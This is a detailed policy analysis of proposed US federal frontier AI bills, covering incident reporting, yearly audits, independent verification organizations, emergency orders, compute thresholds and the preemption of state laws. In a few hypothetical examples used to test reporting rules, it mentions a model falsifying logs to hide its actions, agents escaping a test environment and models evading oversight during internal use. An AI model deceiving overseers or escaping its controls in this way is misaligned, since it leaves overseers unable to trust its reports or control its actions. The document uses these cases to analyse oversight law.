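A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the under secretary, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois. The deadline for life-threatening incidents would also match those states' 24 hours, but the developer would have to warn a law enforcement agency. Birch and Cedar would also send the under secretary regular summaries of the risks from their internal use, as they already would under the state laws.

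### The yearly audit

Birch and Cedar would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks. The rules on the auditor's independence, access to records and publication of the results closely resemble those in Illinois.

The deadline for hiring the first auditor is the same as the deadline for publishing the framework. An auditor who started immediately would have almost no record of compliance to examine, so the first useful audit might come well over a year after the bill became law.

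This audit would not judge whether the framework was good enough. Only Cedar would face that question, from its IVO.

### How an IVO would assess a developer

To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it planned to test a developer's safeguards. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

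Suppose Cedar has built the model from the previous section that could help an attacker disable a regional power grid. California's definition of catastrophic risk might not cover this model, but the FRONTIER Act's probably would, because it includes help with cyber weapons. Cedar's IVO would then go through these steps:

1. It assesses Cedar's safeguards and sends its report to Cedar and the under secretary at the same time. It must do this at least every six months.
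2. Cedar has 14 days to explain what it has done, or plans to do, about any recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Cedar sends the under secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermined an earlier assessment, the IVO would have to send another report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

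Cedar would not need the IVO's approval to release the model, and the bill does not clearly require it to follow the IVO's recommendations. Cedar could be fined for failing to respond, but perhaps not for responding that it would take no action. The under secretary's rules would cover "circumstances mandating corrective action," so they might require Cedar to act in some cases.

The standard for the assessment is also weaker than it first appears. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In the earlier example, the chance of a successful attack was 0.5 percent and the damage would be $20 billion. The expected harm is:

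0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million.

If Cedar expected the model to bring $1 billion in benefits, it would easily pass the bill's test, which compares total benefits with total risk. Yet a careful company would have waited, because a $50 million delay would have reduced the expected harm by $80 million. The test does not take into account whether the developer could cheaply make the model safer. An IVO could give extra weight to mass deaths, or insist on the delay anyway, but the definition does not require either.

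### Fines and state attorneys general

The maximum fine for breaking the reporting, audit or IVO rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately. A company that reported an incident ten days late could owe:

10 × $1 million = $10 million.

That is half of Alder's revenue over three years, but Cedar's revenue averages about $27 million a day. A violation lasting a full year would cost Cedar at most $365 million, less than 4 percent of its average annual revenue. Courts could also order a company to comply, which might worry Cedar more than the fine.

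Birch and Cedar would also have to register with the under secretary, list their main owners and pay a fee before they could develop or operate a frontier model. The fine for failing to do so would be $10,000 a day. The bill gives the under secretary no power to reject a company that files the correct information and pays, so this is not a licensing system.

The US attorney general could sue to enforce all these duties. State attorneys general could also do so if they had opted in to receive the companies' reports. They would normally have to notify federal officials first, and could not sue over violations already part of a federal case. A later federal case would put the state's case on hold.

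Trahan's office argued that joint enforcement in the June draft would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure." Joint enforcement would help most if federal officials took no action. A weak federal case would block state cases, which could resume only if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending." The secretary would have to state the facts and main reasons in writing. An order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users, such as people in other countries.

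If time was short, the secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent to wait. The table shows the longest timetable before a renewal.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
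| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide, if the developer waited until day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 expires unless the secretary renews it |

A developer that requested a hearing on the first day would get a decision within 30 days, and the provisional order would expire a week later unless the secretary made it final. The secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, though a Commerce Department official could run the hearing. The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for 90 days each, but would need a new finding each time.

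A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary had issued a final one. It would then have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

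These rules would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June, but they might not have ended the Fable 5 restrictions sooner. Those restrictions lasted 18 days. Under the bill, a provisional order could have blocked the model for that long before the secretary had to decide anything, and no court could have reviewed the evidence in that time. But Anthropic would have been entitled to see the information behind the order, and the order would have had to list the conditions for lifting it.

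The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask the court to block any restriction that bypassed the procedure.

This would discourage officials from improvising, but whether the clause applies depends on the reason for the restriction. The government could still use export controls if its main concern was, for example, that a foreign intelligence service might copy the model. It could also cite a danger too small to count as catastrophic. So officials might have more freedom to restrict a model if they claimed it was less dangerous. Courts would have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

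### Powerful models below 10^26 operations

All of these duties depend on the 10^26 threshold, which some of the most advanced models no longer reach. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing than this.

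The bill would not cover a company that had never passed the threshold, whatever its revenue or spending. A company that had passed it once would be a frontier developer, but most duties would still apply only to its models above the threshold. If Cedar trained its first model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a more capable one with only 8 × 10^25, most duties would not apply to the second model.

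| Duty | First model | Newer, more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover it | Need not cover it |
| Transparency report | Required | Not required |
| Incident report | Required | Not required |
| Yearly audit | Checks whether Cedar followed its framework | Relevant only if Cedar chose to include the model |
| IVO assessment | Required | Not required |
| Emergency order | Possible | Possible only through an order against a frontier model it derives from |

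An order against the first model would normally cover modified copies and later models trained largely on its outputs. If Cedar had developed the newer model independently, the secretary could not use the emergency power against it. The clause limiting other federal restrictions would not protect the newer model either, because that clause also covers only frontier models. The government could respond to a dangerous model below the threshold only with older powers, such as the export controls it used on Fable 5.

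The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill sensibly aims to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and it tells officials to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. Those improvements usually reduce the computing a dangerous model needs, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and officials could not lower the threshold to keep it covered.

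The June draft would have had CAISI recommend updated definitions to Congress every year, whether broader or narrower. The July bill lets officials only raise the threshold, which protects start-ups and universities from an official who wants to regulate much smaller models and gives companies some certainty. But the bill's existing spending test is a better way to protect them. Congress could let officials lower the threshold, but only for developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI.

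Officials might also struggle to tell which developers had exceeded the computing threshold, because the bill does not require developers to disclose how much computing they used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

### Objections to the bill's safeguards

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI regulation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model would weigh its benefits against its dangers themselves. It credits the sponsors with letting the government halt a release, but argues that the company's initial decision matters too. The group is right, particularly about open-weight models, because an emergency order cannot recover weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

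Supporters can answer that requiring government approval for every frontier model would delay many harmless ones, and that the secretary could act before release if an IVO or employee warned of a danger. This reply is most convincing for companies in Cedar's position. Birch would have no IVO, so the government might not learn of a danger until Birch published its transparency report on the day of release.

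Another objection is that developers would choose and pay the IVOs that assessed them. The top tier would probably contain only a few companies, so an IVO that lost one client could lose much of its income. The bill bars tying payment for the yearly audit to its results, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the under secretary.

Trahan's office argued that private IVOs would adapt faster than a federal regulator. IVOs would also have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licenses for approving inadequate safeguards. But that risk may influence them less than the risk of displeasing a client, since catastrophes are rare and an IVO could approve weak safeguards for years before anything went wrong. It would be safer for the under secretary to assign IVOs and pay them from fees on developers.

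IVOs would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, though this immunity would not extend to the developers. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A utility that lost $2 billion of equipment could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had deliberately ignored the danger. Some protection is reasonable, because a single claim of that size could bankrupt an IVO, and few organizations would accept the work at that risk. But a cap on damages would limit the risk in much the same way while keeping some penalty for carelessness.

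The IVO system would also start slowly. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the under secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. If officials took the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed an IVO the day they finished, Cedar could wait until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire one. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the IVO market to take years to develop, while the override of state laws would begin immediately.

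The group also says, with slight exaggeration, that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident. But the under secretary would not have to review reports from the public, and the channel does not cover other violations, such as a false transparency report. The bill also does not protect employees from retaliation. The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, and restoring that section would place little burden on developers. Without it, an engineer at Birch could lose her job for telling the government that the company was ignoring its own framework.

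## Which state laws the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would override

The June draft of the Great American AI Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act would both replace state frontier AI laws with federal duties. The June draft would bar state rules on the development of AI models for three years. The July bill would permanently bar certain state requirements on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave more state law in place than the June draft, but its loose drafting could let it override more than its sponsors describe.

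### The two preemption clauses

Section 121 of the June draft would bar states from establishing, keeping in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. "Development" means what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

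Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how a developer manages catastrophic risk, what its tests for that risk found, or related facts about a model;
- letting outsiders audit, verify or certify a developer's work on catastrophic risk;
- reporting safety or security incidents involving an AI model to a government.

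| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| General laws | Exempt | Exempt if they do not target AI developers |
| Laws on use and deployment | Exempt | Exempt if they put no duties on developers about training, evaluating or releasing models |
| Common law claims, such as negligence | Exempt | No separate exemption |
| Laws protecting children from AI | No separate exemption | Exempt |
| State governments' own use of AI | No separate exemption | Exempt |
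| Expiry | Three years after enactment | None |

The lack of an exemption for common law claims probably matters little, because ordinary negligence rules apply to everyone and so do not target AI developers. A court might still reject a claim that a developer was negligent for not hiring an outside auditor.

The July clause also seems to leave states some room for direct safety rules. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the June draft would stop states from requiring companies to test models before release. The July bill lists outside audits and the disclosure of test results, but not in-house testing. Read literally, it would let a state require in-house tests, or even ban the release of a model that failed them. A developer could argue that such a ban conflicts with Congress's choice to leave the first decision on release to companies, and a court might agree.

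### Does the June draft override the frontier laws?

The Washington Examiner described several state measures, including Illinois's SB 315, and reported that the Great American AI Act "would not override those laws." But Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and listed other laws that it would "preempt." Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between the two terms.

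The draft appears to override the core of all three laws, which require large developers to explain how they test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide on release. The draft's definition of development includes "evaluating and deciding, prior to deployment," whether a model meets safety thresholds. "Federalize" here means replacing a state rule with a federal one that state attorneys general may enforce. New York could sue a company for missing the draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports, but could no longer enforce its own 72-hour deadline.

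The Examiner was probably right about some of the other measures it described, such as New York's law on AI in advertising, which concerns how companies use AI. Parts of the frontier laws might survive for the same reason. For example, a duty to report deaths caused by a released model arguably regulates what happens after deployment. If so, California could require incident reports about models on the market but not about models still in the laboratory. The sponsors probably didn't want this, since they listed the frontier laws as a whole.

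### Where development ends and deployment begins

The June draft depends on a distinction between developers, who train models, and deployers, who put them into products. The distinction is appealing because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, while a deployer can adjust a product for each state.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that deployers cannot make the changes many state laws call for, because they have no access to a model's weights or training data. ARI says a company can stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm only by training the model differently. It adds that evidence of discrimination by an algorithm often exists only in the developer's records.

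*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay defending the draft's preemption clause, replies that companies can make chatbots safer without retraining them. They can filter outputs, change a chatbot's standing instructions, add parental controls or direct users to a crisis line. Many chatbot companies don't have their own model to retrain.

The essay's main criticism is that Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher, wrote about "AI development" when the draft covers only "AI *model* development." The draft defines a model as its weights alone. By the essay's estimate, companies release only dozens of significant new frontier models a year, while people build at least hundreds of thousands of AI systems on top of existing models. State laws often call the builders of those systems "developers," but the draft would treat most of their work as deployment.

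The essay is right about the definition, but some state laws would still be hard to classify. Suppose one state requires chatbots to show a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide. A company can comply by adding a detector, so the law would almost certainly survive. Another state bans the release of any model that encourages children to harm themselves. A company that runs its own chatbot might comply with filters, but one that publishes its model's weights would have to change the training, because users can run the model without the filters. If courts look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did with California's slaughterhouse rules, they might uphold the second law against the company that runs its own chatbot and block it against the one that publishes its weights.

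The draft is harder to apply to updated models. It defines a model by its weights, so a retrained version is arguably a new model that nobody has deployed yet. If a state ordered a company to retrain a chatbot that had been on sale for a year, the company could argue that the order regulated the development of a new model.

A model that a company uses only internally might never count as deployed, because the draft's general definition of "deploy" requires making a model available to a third party. The draft could then bar states from regulating internal use for three years, even if the model was writing most of the company's software.

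The July bill avoids much of this dispute. It exempts laws that specifically protect minors from AI, apparently even when a company has to retrain its model to comply. A chatbot law that protects adults would usually survive too, because it would fall outside the three areas unless it required the listed kinds of disclosures, audits or incident reports.

### Eight state laws under each bill

Five of the laws in the table do not deal specifically with frontier models. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and its SB 942 makes companies with more than a million monthly users watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, bans, among other things, developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Colorado's SB 189 replaced the state's 2024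 act on AI in important decisions with a narrower law. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act makes chatbot operators protect minors and respond to users who express suicidal thoughts.

The July column is based mainly on the House of Representatives' text of the bill.

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Overridden, according to Trahan's office, Bullock and ARI | Disputed: Trahan's office names it as a target, but the word "new" may spare it |
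| New York RAISE Act | Overridden, according to the same three | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Illinois SB 315 | Overridden, according to the same three; the Washington Examiner disagrees | Disputed, for the same reason |
| California AB 2013 | Overridden, according to Trahan's office and Bullock; only partly, according to *A Missing Word* | Kept: its summaries do not concern catastrophic risk |
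| California SB 942 | Partly overridden, according to Trahan's office | Kept: watermarks are outside the three areas |
| Texas TRAIGA | Disputed: Bullock expects it to fall, *A Missing Word* to survive | Kept: its bans are outside the three areas |
| Colorado SB 189 | Disputed: Bullock expects it to fall, *A Missing Word* expects most of it to survive | Kept: it does not concern catastrophic risk |
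| Idaho chatbot law | Disputed: Bullock is unsure, *A Missing Word* expects it to survive | Kept: it falls outside the three areas, and its rules for minors are also exempt |

*A Missing Word* makes the better case about whether the June draft would preempt the three disputed laws, in Texas, Idaho and Colorado. Texas does not let its attorney general seek civil penalties over an AI system that nobody has deployed. Idaho's law places its duties on whoever offers the chatbot and protects the model's developer from liability when a separate company breaks the rules. DLA Piper also expects laws on companion chatbots to survive. Colorado's law covers some companies that train models, but a court could block it for those companies and leave it in force for everyone else. Bullock's view that the draft would "almost certainly" preempt the Texas and Colorado laws therefore seems too strong.

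The essay's description of the June clause as "extremely narrow" conflicts with the sponsors' own list. Trahan's office counted part of the watermarking law as preempted, even though a company can usually add a watermark after a model has produced an image, without changing the model. The draft offered only voluntary federal standards in its place. The essay also says the clause might reach parts of AB 2013 and some California privacy rules on training automated decision tools. By both accounts, the June draft could override more than the three frontier laws.

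### Does "new" spare laws already in force?

The July bill's reach over the frontier laws themselves depends on the meaning of "new." The text bars only laws that impose "new" obligations, and does not define the word. But a summary of the bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes section 9 as aimed at closely related frontier safety statutes and gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples.

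It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act becomes law. California and New York could then keep enforcing their existing laws, and developers would have to follow both sets of rules. States still could not strengthen those laws in the three areas.

"New" could also mean obligations that the federal act does not contain. On that reading, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, because the federal deadline is the same. It would probably lose its requirement that published frameworks cover the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use, because the act has no such requirement.

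The sponsors seem to have meant something broader than either reading. Their best textual argument is that the clause stops states from "enforcing" laws as well as adopting them, which would be odd wording if existing laws were to stay in force. But "enforce" would still have a purpose if it applied only to later laws, such as one a state passed in defiance of Congress. The June draft also stopped states from "continuing in effect" their laws on model development, but the July clause omits those words.

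Judges who focus on the text would give a sponsor's summary little weight, so the state laws have a reasonable chance of surviving. Illinois would be a particularly difficult case because its legislature created the audit duty in 2026, but developers do not have to hire an auditor until 2028. If the federal bill became law in 2027, a court would have to decide whether the duty was new, since Illinois would already have enacted it but nobody would yet have to obey it.

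Congress could settle the question by deleting "new," which would override the existing laws, or by exempting laws that states passed before a fixed date.

### Developers that neither government could regulate

The bill's frontier duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9 protects a much larger group, because it defines an "artificial intelligence developer" as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use, unless the entity only deploys the model.

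A company that had never trained a model above 8 × 10^25 operations would therefore owe the federal government no transparency or incident reports, and states could not impose such duties either. Michigan's pending bill could not apply its transparency and audit rules to cheaper models. The three existing frontier laws use the same threshold as the federal bill, so it would not immediately remove any protection against smaller models. But neither the states nor the federal under secretary could lower their thresholds as those models became more dangerous.

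Similar gaps exist above the threshold. Federal law would require only the very largest developers to get outside assessments of whether their safeguards were adequate. A state could not require these assessments for a company with $900 million in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years, even if that company had built the most dangerous model on the market.

The sponsors might defend the broad definition as a way to protect small companies. Trahan's office made a similar argument about AB 2013, which has no size threshold and covers start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier laboratories. Congress could reasonably decide that small developers need no rules on catastrophic risk. But the bill is meant to replace state regulation with federal regulation, and it should say so if it instead leaves these companies with neither. Limiting section 9 to developers with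 federal duties would solve most of the problem.

### Incidents that are not catastrophic

Section 9 limits its disclosure and audit rules to catastrophic risk, but its clause on incident reports has no such general limit. That clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," and its examples include stolen weights and the failure of a safety measure.

Suppose a state requires companies that build AI tools for reading brain scans to tell its health department whenever a tool misses a stroke and a patient is injured. Section 9 could block this law because it requires AI developers to report safety incidents to a state agency, even though no single injury comes close to a catastrophe as the bill defines it. The exemption for general laws would not protect the law, because it targets AI developers. The exemption for laws on deployment would not protect it either if the state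 placed the duty on the company that trained the model. The FRONTIER Act would not require the company to report the injury to anyone.

A state could avoid the problem by making hospitals report all serious injuries, whether or not AI was involved. It would then learn about injured patients, but might not learn about faults that the developer had noticed across several hospitals.

Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the clause, as drafted, could extend to laws protecting patients and consumers. A court might read it more narrowly because its heading is "Frontier AI incident reporting" and most of its examples suggest serious failures of advanced models. But another part of the clause specifically mentions events that bear on catastrophic harm, which suggests that the first part is not limited to such events. Congress could easily fix this by adding the word "catastrophic" to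 the first part.

### The gap between the override and the federal duties

Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Most of the federal duties would begin later. The table assumes that the president signs the bill on July 1, 2027, and that courts read section 9 as overriding existing state laws.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | States lose their power to enforce rules in the three areas. Federal transparency reports on new models begin, and the commerce secretary can issue emergency orders |
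| December 28, 2027 | The 180 days for writing federal rules and opening a channel for incident reports run out |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties would have begun |
| July 1, 2028 | Large developers must have a federal safety framework, hire an auditor and register |
| December 28, 2028 | The very largest developers must hire an IVO, if officials licensed the first one exactly a year earlier |

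For the first year, no law would require a developer to publish a safety framework or follow one. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, since they would need new ones soon, but they could drop an inconvenient commitment without explaining why. A state could still sue a company that deceived customers about its safety practices, because general consumer protection laws would remain in force.

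Incident reporting requirements would have a gap of up to six months. If a company discovered on September 1, 2027 that its model had been falsifying logs to hide attempted break-ins, the state deadlines would no longer apply, and the required federal reporting channel might not open for another 118 days. Until then, the company would have to alert the authorities only if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

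The delay to the Illinois audit would be shorter. Large developers would have to hire a federal auditor by July 1, 2028, six months after the state's deadline. The IVO requirement could take much longer to begin. If officials licensed no IVO, the requirement would never take effect, but the ban on state verification rules would continue.

The Commerce Department, which would write the rules, has missed AI deadlines before, including the one for its list of burdensome state laws. The FRONTIER Act has no provision that restores state authority if the department is late again.

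The June draft also had a gap, because it gave large developers up to a year to hire an IVO. The federal duties and the override would both have expired after three years, so states could have lost their audit rules for three years in exchange for about two years of federal audits. Congress could avoid this problem in either bill by overriding each kind of state rule only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

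### Should Congress replace only the laws it duplicates?

Bullock wants federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports to replace only state rules on the same subjects. He calls this "one-to-one preemption."

He thinks the federal part of the trade is worth having. He writes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. He also expects auditors in Illinois to compete for clients by being lenient, because developers pay them and the state law sets only vague standards for their work. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules on both subjects, and he argues that it should start building the expertise to do so before a crisis requires it.

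But Bullock concludes that the June draft would do more harm than good as written. He worries less about the existing laws it would suspend than about the laws states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI becomes more capable and its risks harder to deny. State legislators have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a federal framework that suits 2026 could stay in place long after it became inadequate. Bullock (2025) had already argued that Congress could not divide authority over AI between itself and the states "in a single stroke."

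Bullock expects that most AI safety advocates and some child safety groups would support the June draft, or stop opposing it, if its sponsors could show that it replaced only the three frontier laws.

The sponsors argue for a single national standard that several governments can enforce. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan said the choice was how the country would govern AI, not whether. They wrote that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all 50, and that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Representative Erin Houchin defended the draft as a way to avoid falling behind China while letting states and parents protect children (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

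Sharing enforcement with the states would reduce the risk of federal neglect, but state officials could enforce only the standard Congress chose. If a 72-hour deadline proved too long for incidents involving autonomous agents, a state could sue companies that missed the deadline but could not shorten it.

Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders feared Congress would stop them from regulating AI and limiting its worst effects. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the June draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, and called this a "generational mistake." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, supported the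 effort in general but objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime."

The July bill comes much closer to Bullock's trade. Its three areas match the main federal duties, and it exempts child safety laws. But it does not limit the override to developers with federal duties, and it drops the three-year expiry. Trahan's office had defended that expiry as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged" as the technology changed. Without the expiry, states that wanted their authority back would have to persuade both chambers and the president to change the law.

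The narrower clause also has a drawback for the sponsors. Conflicting state rules on training would do more to justify a national standard than conflicting paperwork does, because a developer can write a different report for each state far more easily than it can train a different model for each one. The June draft would have blocked state training rules, while the July bill mostly blocks paperwork requirements. If several states began to dictate how companies train their models, Congress might have to return to the question.

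## Federal minimum standards that leave stricter state laws in force

On November 19, 2026, members of the House released two proposals that would let states regulate frontier AI more strictly than the federal government does. Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would keep state standards that are stronger than the federal ones, while the bill's July text would bar state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The SAFE AI Act would set federal minimum standards. Its sponsors are Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat.

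Both sets of sponsors released summaries and promised to publish the full text later. Trahan did so in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The exact wording, which would determine how many state laws stay in force, was not yet available.

### What the two proposals would add

Trahan's revision would also let federal officials order developers to correct problems, and it would create an Office of AI Security. Under the July text, a very large developer could apparently respond to a critical safety assessment by saying it would do nothing. The power to order corrections would close that gap, provided officials could use it before the developer released the model. The office would also need money, because the July text created a new regulator without authorizing funds for it.

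The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more disclosure, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Violations would bring civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger." Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy said it would have outsiders check the companies' work and leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

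| | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter state rules | Barred in three areas | Kept if stronger than the federal standard | Allowed |
| Main power over a dangerous model | Emergency orders | Orders to correct problems | Emergency authority |
| Republican sponsors | Jay Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin | None announced | Celeste Maloy |
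| Form | Introduced bill | Section-by-section summary | Outline |

The two November proposals overlap enough that their sponsors could merge them. Trahan and Beyer had already led a bipartisan call together in September for House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)).

### How would anyone decide that a state rule is stronger?

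Some federal minimum standards are easy to apply. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so a state minimum of $15 is clearly stricter. Safety rules are harder to compare because they differ in several ways at once.

Suppose federal law keeps the July bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, and a state sets a 24-hour deadline but does not count deception by a model as an incident. Suppose also that a developer has three incidents in 2028.

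| Incident | Federal deadline | State deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Agents escape a test environment | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| A model falsifies logs to hide its actions | 72 hours | No report |

The state would hear about two of the incidents 48 hours before federal officials, but would not hear about the third. Whether the state's law counts as stricter depends on how Congress says to compare the two laws.

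A court could compare each duty separately. The state's deadline is shorter, so it would remain in force for thefts and escapes, and the developer would still have to report all three incidents to the federal government.

A court could instead compare the two laws as a whole. The Clean Air Act takes a similar approach to California's car emission standards, which must be at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate." A judge would have to decide whether two faster reports outweigh one missing report. If the state's law failed the comparison, the state would also lose its 24-hour deadline, even though that deadline was stricter than the federal one.

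Congress could also avoid the comparison in most cases by following the model of the federal medical privacy rules. These override a state law only if it conflicts with them, and even then they leave it in force if it protects patients' privacy better. The developer in the example can obey both reporting laws, so the laws don't conflict and no one has to decide which is stronger. Although the state's definition is narrower, the developer must still report the falsified logs under federal law.

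This last approach is the most workable for incident reports, but it would let states keep weaker and duplicate rules along with the stronger ones. A bill that protected only stronger rules could remove more paperwork, as the table shows. The table assumes that Trahan's revision keeps the July duties and overrides state rules on the same subject unless they are stronger.

| Existing state rule | Compared with the July duties | If only stronger rules survive | If states can add any rule |
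|---|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day deadline for incident reports | Weaker | Overridden | Stays |
| New York's 72-hour deadline | The same | Probably overridden | Stays |
| All three states' rule that frameworks cover models evading oversight in internal use | Stronger | Stays | Stays |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Similar, but covers some companies that spend too little on AI to need a federal audit | Stays at least for those companies | Stays |

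A stricter rule is also not always safer. A state that required developers to publish every detail of how they test AI models for biological weapons risks would have a stronger disclosure rule, but the details might help someone make a weapon. Congress would therefore have to define "stronger" as better at reducing catastrophic risk, which courts would find harder to judge than which of two deadlines is shorter.

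Who decides whether a state law is stricter than the federal standard could matter as much as the test they apply. If courts decide, companies and states might wait years, and judges in different parts of the country could disagree. An agency could decide faster. Under the main federal law on financial privacy, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines whether a state law gives consumers more protection, and any interested party can ask it to rule. But an AI regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to a president who has ordered officials to challenge state AI laws. It could find that few state rules were stricter than the federal standard, so the law would protect few of them.

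### The case for a floor

On September 16, 2026, while senators were negotiating a bill that would have blocked some state laws, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories included Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for three things:

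- binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies;
- mandatory independent evaluations, including before companies use models internally;
- a strong federal floor that states could exceed.

They called these the minimum they would expect of a federal law and wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." They cited the summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, and whistleblowers' accounts, as evidence that voluntary transparency was not enough.

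Their objection is convincing against a weak federal law, but less so against a strong one. If Congress required government-set standards and independent testing before release, it would be asking for more than any of the three states does, so overriding their laws would remove little protection at first.

The better argument for a floor in that case is that the federal standard might not stay strong. Congress could fail to update it, or an administration could decline to enforce it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, for example, officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. With a floor, a state could cover a dangerous model below the threshold without waiting for Congress.

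House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the Great American AI Act within hours of its release in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* reported that the commission, which includes Ted Lieu, was preparing policies for a possible Democratic majority. The article also described a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

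The commission's opposition mattered little to the bill's chances while Republicans controlled the House. From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, and they are unlikely to bring up one that their commission opposes. That gives Trahan a practical reason to accept stronger state standards.

### The case for one standard

Supporters of a single standard object that a federal floor would keep the differing state rules that a national law was supposed to end, and could add to them. From January 2027, a developer that offers a frontier model nationwide will have to report a serious incident to three states. A floor would add a fourth report, whereas a federal ceiling would replace the three state reports with one.

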